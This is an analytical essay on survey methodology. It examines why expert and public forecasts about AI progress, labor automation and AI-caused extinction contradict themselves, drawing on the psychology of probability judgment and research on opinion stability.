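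The public's failure rate is high, though somewhat lower than random answers would produce. Someone who wrote down four different numbers at random would fail the range check for any one year half the time, because the overall forecast would be as likely to be the highest or lowest of the four as to fall in between. For labor force participation in 2030 alone, 268 of the 401 members of the public remained in the analysis, so about a third failed.

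These exclusions did not change the results much. Economists' median forecast for overall growth stayed at 2.5% for both years, and their 2030 forecast for the rapid scenario went from 3.5% to 3.3%. AI experts' forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%. The team removed more than a third of participants from the public sample, but the public's growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress only fell from 5% to 4.5%. A group median can apparently stay almost the same whether or not a third of respondents contradict themselves. So a steady median, such as ESPAI's 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in three successive rounds, is very weak evidence that individual respondents are coherent.

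People's answers to different questions are related. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 under rapid progress had a median forecast of 46.6% for labor force participation in 2050 in that scenario, compared with 58% for the others. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, also reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that this needn't have happened, because somebody can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about HLMI. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving that influences many of their answers, but it isn't precise enough to keep four separate numbers in the right order.

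### AGI and "rapid progress"

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also lets researchers compare one person's answers, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, panelists gave dates for both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a scenario of "rapid AI progress", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

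The AGI question requires a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Rapid progress is more demanding in several ways, since it includes prize-winning novels, years of research compressed into days or weeks, and software engineering better than any human's. Its description doesn't mention every occupation, so a panelist could conceivably expect it before AGI, but that would be odd. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave doesn't compare the two sets of dates.

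Two waves did seem to contradict each other. The institute originally reported that the average expert in 2025 saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but the panel appeared to think rapid progress by 2030 more likely than AGI by 2039.

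The contradiction came from the report, because LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the scenario that best matched the world, not how probable rapid progress was. Two people with very different beliefs about AI could both answer 23%. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, and answers with the average. Asking for the best match also makes "rapid" easier to choose, since the world only has to be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one.

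After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives the 23% as a share of panelists. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, argues that respondents probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated. If many of them did give a probability, at least some people's answers really do conflict with the AGI dates. Karger and colleagues later used a clearer version, which asks for the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice.

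LEAP has also asked the same people the same question twice. Panelists estimate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. These forecasts are fairly steady for nine months of fast-moving news, but one level is a wide margin, since it separates credit cards from electricity.

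### Step-by-step estimates

About 650 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI also rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below "even chance", defined as 40% to 60%.

That doesn't conflict with a 5% or 10% chance of extinction. Even someone who believes that AI can destroy humanity only by seeking power could give 30% to the trait and 10% to extinction. A respondent who put the trait below 10% and extinction from loss of control at 20% would be harder to understand, but could still be consistent if they expected the danger to come after 2043.

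Grace and colleagues note that power-seeking is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He breaks a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
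| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith calculated his total by multiplying his estimates for the six steps, so it couldn't be inconsistent with them. The same is true for anyone else who multiplies the six numbers. To find out whether a person's views on the steps match their view of the whole, researchers have to ask for the total separately, preferably before the person sees the steps.

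Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, although the steps printed in the paper still give 5%. He had changed his mind, so this isn't a contradiction. But small increases in the steps are enough to double the product. If the first five go up to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is 10.4%. Many people who answer in round numbers would find it hard to say whether they believe 40% or 46%, so a direct total twice as high as the product could be due to rounding alone. A total ten times as high would require very different answers to most of the steps.

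## What in the way people judge probabilities would produce these answers?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s how to get people to rate part of an event as more probable than the whole event. In several of their experiments, as in the AI surveys, separate groups answered slightly different questions about the future. The resulting explanations fit some of the AI researchers' conflicting answers well, but none fits all of them.

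### Adding a cause to an outcome

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. The other judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

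They call this the conjunction fallacy, because people judge a conjunction ("A and B") to be more probable than one of its parts. The table puts three of their results next to the extinction answers from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
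| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Humans can't control AI | 16.2% | 19.4% | 1.2 |

The first three rows give geometric means, so the last ratio isn't strictly comparable with the others. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. Students, not professionals, answered the flood question.

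Tversky and Kahneman think that when people see a cause next to an outcome, they find it natural to judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. That probability is usually higher than the chance of both happening, and it pulls the estimate up. In their experiments, naming a cause or motive tended to raise the estimate if it explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't the first thing people would have thought of. They suspected that the effect was weaker for oil than for Poland because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

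By autumn 2023, loss of control was probably the best-known way AI might destroy humanity, so a small effect is about what one would expect. A plausible but less familiar cause, such as a faulty AI warning that starts a nuclear war, should then produce a larger reversal. AI Impacts hasn't published a test of this.

The 100-year wording of the extinction question is a useful check because it adds a deadline but no cause. It shouldn't make extinction seem more likely, and its mean was lower than the broad question's. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar contrast among students who read about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% wrongly chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., and so no longer helped explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

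The dates are harder to explain this way. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires success at every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires success at every job, so both are conjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman note that people generally overestimate the probability of conjunctions. This could help explain why the HLMI date is so early, but it would apply to FAOL too, which respondents put decades later. They gave the FAOL date after considering particular jobs, so here more detail went with a lower probability.

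### Wording that reduces the error

Small changes to a question can prevent most conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then varied the wording:

| Form of the question | Share giving the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
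| Percentages, after also estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

Counting individual men apparently makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes much further, arguing that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by using frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings.

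This dispute matters less for the AI surveys than it might seem, because everybody in the heart-attack experiment saw both questions. Frequencies helped them compare the two, but a respondent who sees only one wording has nothing to compare. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave each group only one question. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" four pages of a novel would contain, and asked the other about seven-letter words with "n" in the second-to-last place. Every "-ing" word also fits the second description, but the median estimate was 13.4 in the first group and 4.7 in the second, even though both groups were estimating frequencies.

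Mathematical training has the same limitation. Students who had taken statistics made fewer errors on the heart-attack question (28%). But on another problem, people with advanced training in statistics and decision theory did no better than beginners when each saw only one of the two descriptions. They did better only when the questions made the overlap obvious. AI researchers know that a part can't be more probable than the whole, but they can't apply that rule when each respondent sees only one of the two questions.

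### What a question brings to mind

People find "-ing" words easily because the ending helps them search their memory. Tversky later worked this idea into a general account with Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. In the basic version,

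judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where H is the description in question, A is the alternative to it, and s is the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for each.

Unpacking a description, by naming some of the things it covers, usually brings more evidence to mind. People therefore give "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" a higher probability than "death from a natural cause". Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability they give to the original description.

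The loss-of-control question fits this account only loosely, because it asks about one cause of extinction from AI rather than unpacking all of them. Still, "future AI advances" is vague. If people think of little that could go wrong when they read it, but think of a definite danger when they read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the narrower description can have more support than the broader one.

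Unpacking fits the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) better. Someone judging whether machines will be able to do every job by 2047 has to weigh that against the possibility that at least one job will still need a human. The preceding questions about surgeons and other jobs unpack that possibility, because each names a job that machines might still be unable to do by then.

The late date for surgeons also has the same structure as the extinction reversal, which is easier to see in terms of failure. "Machines can't yet do a surgeon's job in 2047" is one way for "there is something machines can't yet do better and more cheaply than people in 2047" to be true. Respondents gave the first statement a probability of at least 50%, and the HLMI forecast puts the second at 50%. If HLMI covers surgery, a specific obstacle again got at least as high a probability as the broader category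 that contains it.

But the effects differ greatly in size. If we treat each group's average as one person's answer, naming loss of control raised the odds of catastrophe by about a quarter, from 0.19 (a probability of 16.2%) to 0.24 (19.4%). The HLMI forecast for 2047 is 50%, or odds of 1, while the FAOL forecast is below 20%, or odds below 0.25. If thinking about jobs caused all of that difference, it must have reduced the odds of full automation by a factor of more than four. Six questions about occupations seem unlikely to have had so large an effect, so different meanings of "task" and "job" probably explain some of the difference.

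Some evidence also suggests that AI researchers don't respond strongly to reminders. Before the extinction question, many respondents had rated a list of worrying scenarios that included powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, or had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Loss of control can hardly have been a new thought to them by then. In the 2023 question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, Grace and colleagues gave a random half of respondents a fifth example of such research, about bias in AI, and found that it made no difference. This result is only weak evidence against unpacking, because the question didn't ask for a probability and the other half still saw four examples.

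Support theory's formula requires the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. So if AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that all jobs are automatable by 2047 and another for the chance that at least one is not, the answers might not add up to 100%. Idson and colleagues propose an extension of the theory, and their results don't cast doubt on the basic finding that the way an event is described affects how probable people judge it to be.

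### Causes that nobody lists

Unpacking has a counterpart that occurs when a list leaves something out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch was the cause.

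People who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism together. Other people saw a diagram without those three branches. "All other problems" now included the missing causes, so they should have put about 47% there, but they put only 14%. Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that were still visible, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

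If AI researchers think in this way, the HLMI date is too early because "every task" doesn't list the hard ones, and answers to the broad extinction question are too low because it lists no causes. The FAOL and loss-of-control answers would then be better, but not necessarily accurate, because people who see a single named cause may overestimate its probability, as the people with the shortened diagram did with the battery.

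Some of the effect in the experiment may be reasonable. Someone who doesn't see "ignition system" on the diagram might count a worn spark plug under "other engine problems", which was still listed. AI researchers could similarly take loss of control to include cases in which criminals misuse an AI because nobody can stop it. A broad reading of "inability to control" would bring the two extinction questions closer together, but it couldn't justify a higher answer to the narrower question.

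### The number of categories

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered another explanation for the fault-tree results. They suggest that people who have to divide 100% among several categories start from an even split and don't move far enough away from it. The answers then depend on how many categories the researcher offers, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it both when the categories were separate events and when they were ranges of a number. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

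ESPAI respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, so an even split would give "extremely bad" 20%. The extinction question has only two possible outcomes, extinction or no extinction, and an even split would give 50%. Partition dependence could therefore explain why the extinction answers were higher, with a mean of 16.2% compared with 9% for "extremely bad". A simple model is

answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × even split

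where *w* is the strength of the pull. The two means fit this formula if *w* is 0.24 and the average belief is about 5.5%.

The medians rule out this version, however. With a pull of 0.24, even a respondent who thought AI catastrophe was impossible would answer 12% to the extinction question (0.24 × 50%), but at least half of those who got the broad wording answered 5% or less. A strong pull can therefore have affected only a minority, perhaps people with no opinion who wrote 50% when they saw one box and spread their answers out when they saw five.

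The forecasts for FAOL are even further from an even split. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were in effect dividing 100% among four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the following thirty, and everything later. Equal shares would put the chance of FAOL within 20 years at 50%, but the median answer was 2%. Grace and colleagues also report a 2019 survey of AI researchers that used the same five outcomes for HLMI. Its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, so any pull towards 20% could have raised it very little.

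### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found by far the largest wording effect on estimates of AI risk. In connection with its 2022 tournament on existential risks, it asked college graduates from an online panel for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, between the medians for the institute's superforecasters and AI experts.

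The institute then showed people from the same sample about ten events with known odds. A coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a newborn American has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president. People now had to give the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X", and the median answer was 1 in 30 million. The earlier answer of 2% is 1 in 50, so the new one was lower by a factor of 600,000.

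The examples were introduced together with the change from percentages to odds, so it's unclear which mattered more. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of rain or elections and odds with lotteries, so the format alone might suggest what sort of number is appropriate. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a follow-up that left out the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest odds still on the list. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number to express it, so 1 in 30 million is no more trustworthy than 2%.

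Karger also mentions Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and said about 15%. The words people use to describe AI risk are clearly only loosely connected to the probabilities they give.

Examples can also make answers more accurate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her the odds for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the figure he remembered, 1 in 50,000. He hopes that experiments on risks with known frequencies will show which formats produce accurate answers, but he questions how far the results will apply to extinction, which has no base rate.

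The institute had not yet tried the example odds on experts or superforecasters when the interview came out in September 2024. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, although knowledge of AI and mathematical training may make them less prone to it. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If unfamiliarity with small probabilities were inflating the answers, these researchers should have given lower ones. But this isn't strong evidence against the effect, because people who already worry about AI are likely to spend more time thinking about it.

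The response scale can't explain the conflict between the extinction questions, whatever its effect on experts, because all three wordings asked for a percentage and gave no examples. The scale may affect whether people answer 5% or 0.005%, but it can't make loss of control seem more dangerous than AI in general. The reversal also doesn't seem to depend on high numbers. In Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters chose from nine options that started at "less than .01%", and they still rated the invasion and the break together as more probable than the break alone.

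### What respondents think the question means

If a friend asks "Is she a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist?", most people would take the first option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, though logically it includes bank tellers who are. Someone who reads it that way and picks the second option hasn't made a mistake in probability. This has long been one of the main objections to the conjunction fallacy.

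Survey respondents can contrast the two descriptions in this way, however, only if they see both. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about the experiment in Istanbul. The people who judged the break in relations there had never read about an invasion, so they couldn't have understood it as "suspension but no invasion". Similarly, no ESPAI respondent could take "future AI advances" to exclude loss of control because of a wording they hadn't seen.

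The respondents had all seen the question about "extremely bad" outcomes and may have assumed that the extinction question covered something new. A respondent who had already counted extinction under "extremely bad" might think the new answer should also include the chance of disempowerment, and so give a higher number. This would explain part of the mismatch between the two questions without any error in judging probabilities.

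Respondents might also read AI Impacts' mention of loss of control as a hint that experts take it seriously. Tversky and Koehler tested this kind of explanation by asking people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the respondent's own phone number. Since the phone number determined the category, people had no reason to read it as a hint from the researchers. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, so hints can't fully explain inflated estimates of parts.

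Some respondents may also have taken loss of control as a premise. Tversky and Kahneman checked for a similar misreading in the heart-attack problem, which asked what percentage of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. People might have instead estimated how common heart attacks were among men over 55. When a new group was asked that question, their mean answer was 59%. People who had made the conjunction error in the original problem gave a mean of only 45%. If they had misread the question this way, their answers should have been as high as the new group's.

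Misunderstanding is a better explanation for HLMI and FAOL. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. They declined to call this a fallacy, because people may have taken "teacher" to mean a classroom teacher, just as "animal" often doesn't include insects. Survey respondents may similarly have taken "task" to mean something smaller than a job, which would remove the contradiction.

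### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The published answers can't show why naming loss of control raised respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction. The wording may have reminded people of a danger, led them to think about how likely extinction would be if control failed, or sounded like a premise they had to accept. AI Impacts could find out by giving two new versions of the question to random groups of respondents. The first would place the broad wording after a separate question about whether AI companies do enough research on control. The second would state the cause as uncertain: "humans turn out to be unable to control AI, and this causes human extinction".

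| If the current wording | Broad question after a question on control | Cause stated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| reminds people of a danger | Answers rise | Answers stay above the broad question |
| makes them think about extinction given the cause | Little change | Answers stay above the broad question |
| sounds like a premise | Little change | Answers fall below the broad question |

The experiment would need about 960 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in 2023, assuming a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Four groups (the two new versions and the two existing ones) would need more than 3,800 people, which is more than any round has had. If the correlation with each person's "extremely bad" answer is around 0.7, adjusting for that answer would reduce this to about 490 per group, or just under 2,000 in all.

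Support theory and partition dependence are also hard to separate on the "extremely bad" question, because offering five outcomes both reminds people of good futures and adds boxes to fill. AI Impacts could test this by splitting "more or less neutral" into "very slightly good" and "very slightly bad", which would add a box without suggesting a new kind of future. If the probability of "extremely bad" then fell, the number of boxes would be the likely cause.

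Changing the jobs that respondents consider before the FAOL question would help explain the gap in dates. If thinking about obstacles leads people to give later dates, those who first consider cashiers, typists and truck drivers should expect FAOL much sooner than those who first consider surgeons and judges. If the gap comes from what "task" and "occupation" mean, the choice of jobs should matter very little.

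A simpler method is to show respondents both questions and ask them about any conflict. Tversky and Kahneman count an answer as a fallacy only if most of the people who gave it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error of reasoning and should have known better. People who had only understood the words differently would not agree. The statistician Dennis Lindley believed that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". If he was right, researchers who saw the conflict would settle on one consistent view. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people's underlying beliefs are usually incoherent too.

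## Do researchers hold beliefs about the components at all?

Lindley's optimism and Tversky and Kahneman's doubts both assume that people's answers reflect beliefs, but some AI researchers may have no beliefs about these questions. Someone who has never wondered when machines could do every job can still type "50" into a box marked "years". Such an answer, made up on the spot, is called a non-attitude, and it counts as much as one from a person who has thought about the question for a decade.

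Respondents might have no beliefs about the components, beliefs that are too vague or too divided to produce a single number, or definite beliefs that the questions measure badly. Political scientists and philosophers have argued about all three possibilities for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered at random, about 10 would have. The simplest explanation is that six of the 20 had a real opinion and kept it, while the other 14 answered at random and half of them took the same side twice by chance.

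A question about leaving electricity and housing to private business fitted this pattern especially well. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well than the 1958 ones.

Some people will give opinions about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), about a third of respondents took a position on repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which George Bishop and colleagues had invented. Researchers can be more careful. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, some replied that too little was known to give any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.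 Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) can skip almost any question but rarely do.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a milder version in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have many half-formed and partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer from whichever ones come to mind instead of reporting a stored opinion. Their answers can therefore vary without being random. A researcher might predict high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 15 years after watching an impressive demonstration, and in 40 years after an afternoon spent fixing a model's silly mistakes.

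### Vague beliefs and divided beliefs

Some philosophers represent a vague belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Imagine a researcher who can't decide between two views of AI risk:

| | Extinction from AI of any kind | Extinction from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful view | 4% | 3% |
| Gloomy view | 15% | 12% |

If this researcher were asked only about AI of any kind, they could reasonably give any number from 4% to 15%, and might say 5%. If they were asked only about loss of control, they could say 10%, which is also within their range. The two answers look contradictory, although each view is coherent. If the researcher saw both questions together, they would presumably put the numbers in the right order, perhaps 5% for AI of any kind and 4% for loss of control.

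A divided belief is different because each part may be definite. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and never had all three in mind at once, but he corrected the conflict when he noticed it.

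Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), arguing that what a person knows depends on how they are asked. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but they immediately recognise "dreamt" as one. Similarly, "every task" might make an AI researcher think of benchmark results, while "every occupation" might make them think of hospitals and building sites.

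### Definite beliefs, badly measured

Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), a reply to Converse, that voters had stable opinions and that their answers varied because the questions were vague. A person with a fixed view can give a different answer each time if the question is unclear or none of the options quite fits.

The sociologist David Heise had published a simple way to separate the two kinds of instability in 1969. It needs three interviews with the same people:

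reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.3, reliability is also 0.3. Dividing an observed correlation by the reliability gives the correlation between people's underlying opinions, which is 0.3/0.3, or 1. On this analysis, nobody's opinion changed, and the correlations are low only because of measurement error.

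The same correlations would appear if 30% of people never changed their answer and 70% answered at random, so correlations alone can't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen. Achen also argued that errors were nearly as large among well-informed people as among others. But Converse had found that candidates for Congress gave much more consistent sets of answers than the public, which is hard to explain if the questions were the only problem.

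### What would tell them apart

The readings predict different results if researchers answer the same question twice, think for longer before answering, or see that two of their answers conflict:

| | Same question again | More time to think | Seeing the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | Answers scatter widely | Answers can change a lot | People drop either number easily |
| Vague belief | Answers vary within a limited range | The range may narrow a little | People pick any pair in the right order |
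| Divided belief | Each question gets a steady answer | People may notice the conflict themselves | People recognise a mistake and correct it |
| Definite belief, badly measured | Answers vary around a fixed value | Answers get closer to that value | People say they misread a question or made a slip |

Zaller and Feldman's version lies between the first two rows. They would expect answers to become steadier if people thought for longer, because each answer would draw on more considerations.

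### How much had the respondents thought about it?

In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues report these numbers as evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract people with an ideological interest in AI. The low percentages also suggest that many respondents had no worked-out forecast to report.

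Respondents also seem to know little about what their colleagues think. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". But their forecasts range from a few years to never. Researchers who often discussed the subject would probably have noticed how much they disagree.

Knowledge of the main arguments about extinction is also patchy. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is central to the best-known argument that people could lose control of AI, though experts can have an opinion about extinction without knowing the term. The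 least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

If thinking about social impacts affects researchers' answers, those who have thought more about them should answer differently. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought "a little" or "very little".

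The 71% can't be right if the other figures are. In the next table, the group that had thought more has a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The 71% also doesn't fit the total for the whole 2023 sample, in which about 1,030 people gave at least 10%. The two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 other respondents.

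The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict too. Swapping the table's two columns would resolve that conflict, but not the one in the figures for bad outcomes. It also isn't clear which group was larger. As printed, about 40% of respondents had thought at least "a lot" about social impacts, but if the columns are the wrong way round, only about 22% had.

The extinction questions are a safer basis for comparison. The median answer was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought little. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the difference in opinion could be fairly small.

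Even a reliable difference wouldn't show how thinking affects people's answers, because worried people may think more about AI. To separate the two, a survey could ask a random half of respondents to spend ten minutes on the arguments before answering. If their answers differed greatly from the other half's, most people's opinions can't have been very settled.

It would be useful to know whether researchers who have thought more about the subject give more consistent answers. Grace and colleagues don't report a test of this, and nobody else seems to have published one. If the contradictions come from people with no opinion, they should be much rarer among those who have thought a great deal about the subject, whereas prior thought should make little difference if the cause is bad questions, as Achen argued about surveys of voters.

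The 2023 survey probably included enough people who had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive for a rough test on dates. There were about 210 of them. Given how the survey assigned its questions, around 130 would have estimated a date for HLMI and around 60 a date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Those groups are too small to measure the gap between the two dates precisely, but large enough to see whether a difference of 50 years disappears.

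### Do steady group figures mean steady opinions?

The median probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This stability doesn't show that researchers have a settled view. If every respondent in the later rounds had drawn an answer at random from those given in 2016, the median would still have been about 5% each time, even if none of them had an opinion.

The median also obscures a fall in the mean from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean of 7% from a 2019 survey.

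Changes in the forecasts are better evidence that researchers hold real opinions. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI, FAOL and 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier. Respondents who gave the same stock answer in both years, such as "20 years", would have given dates one year later in 2023. But the task dates moved one year earlier on average, so the expected wait fell by about two years.

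The size of the change in HLMI forecasts makes it unlikely that only a few respondents had opinions. In the fixed-probabilities format, the average answer for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years. If only one in five had a real opinion and the rest kept answering at random from the same range, that fifth would have had to shorten their forecasts by more than 60 years on average, which is longer than the entire 38-year wait in the pooled 2022 forecast.

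That argument works against Converse's claim that many people answer as if tossing a coin, but not against Zaller and Feldman's claim that people build answers from whatever is on their minds. After ChatGPT, almost everybody in AI had fresh examples of rapid progress in mind, so people who made up their answers on the spot would have given earlier dates even if they had no existing forecast to revise.

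Differences between groups of respondents are harder for either of them to explain. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019. Random answers would not produce the same pattern in four surveys. Something about the person must affect the answer, though it could be general optimism about technology rather than a view about HLMI in particular.

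The task forecasts have been much less steady over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks. Grace and colleagues found that by the later ESPAI rounds, 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 had later dates than they did originally. AI improved enormously over this period, so it's strange that the forecasts moved earlier and then ended up later than they began.

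A change in the questions may explain some of this. In the fixed-years format, the 2016 survey used periods of 10, 20 and 50 years for tasks, but Zhang and colleagues used 1, 5 and 10. The shorter periods may have led people to think of earlier dates. The forecast for a bestselling novel by an AI moved from 2059 to 2034, a large change to attribute to three years of news. In the format that hadn't changed, people who had also taken part in 2016 gave somewhat later dates for tasks. This may be partly because the new survey used the wording "achieved and made public" instead of just "feasible".

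Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for HLMI in the 2019 survey. If researchers had a definite view of how fast AI was progressing, those who expected HLMI early should also have expected the individual tasks early. Measurement error could hide a weak correlation, but with nearly 300 respondents it probably wouldn't hide a strong one. The two kinds of forecast were correlated in Epoch AI's forecasting survey, perhaps because people who choose to forecast AI benchmarks have thought about how their forecasts fit together.

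### The same people three years later

Finding out whether individuals have steady opinions requires asking the same people again. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, and believed they were the first to do so with forecasts of AI progress. They wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, received 84 replies, and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts to their earlier ones. Both surveys used the same definition of HLMI and the same answer format.

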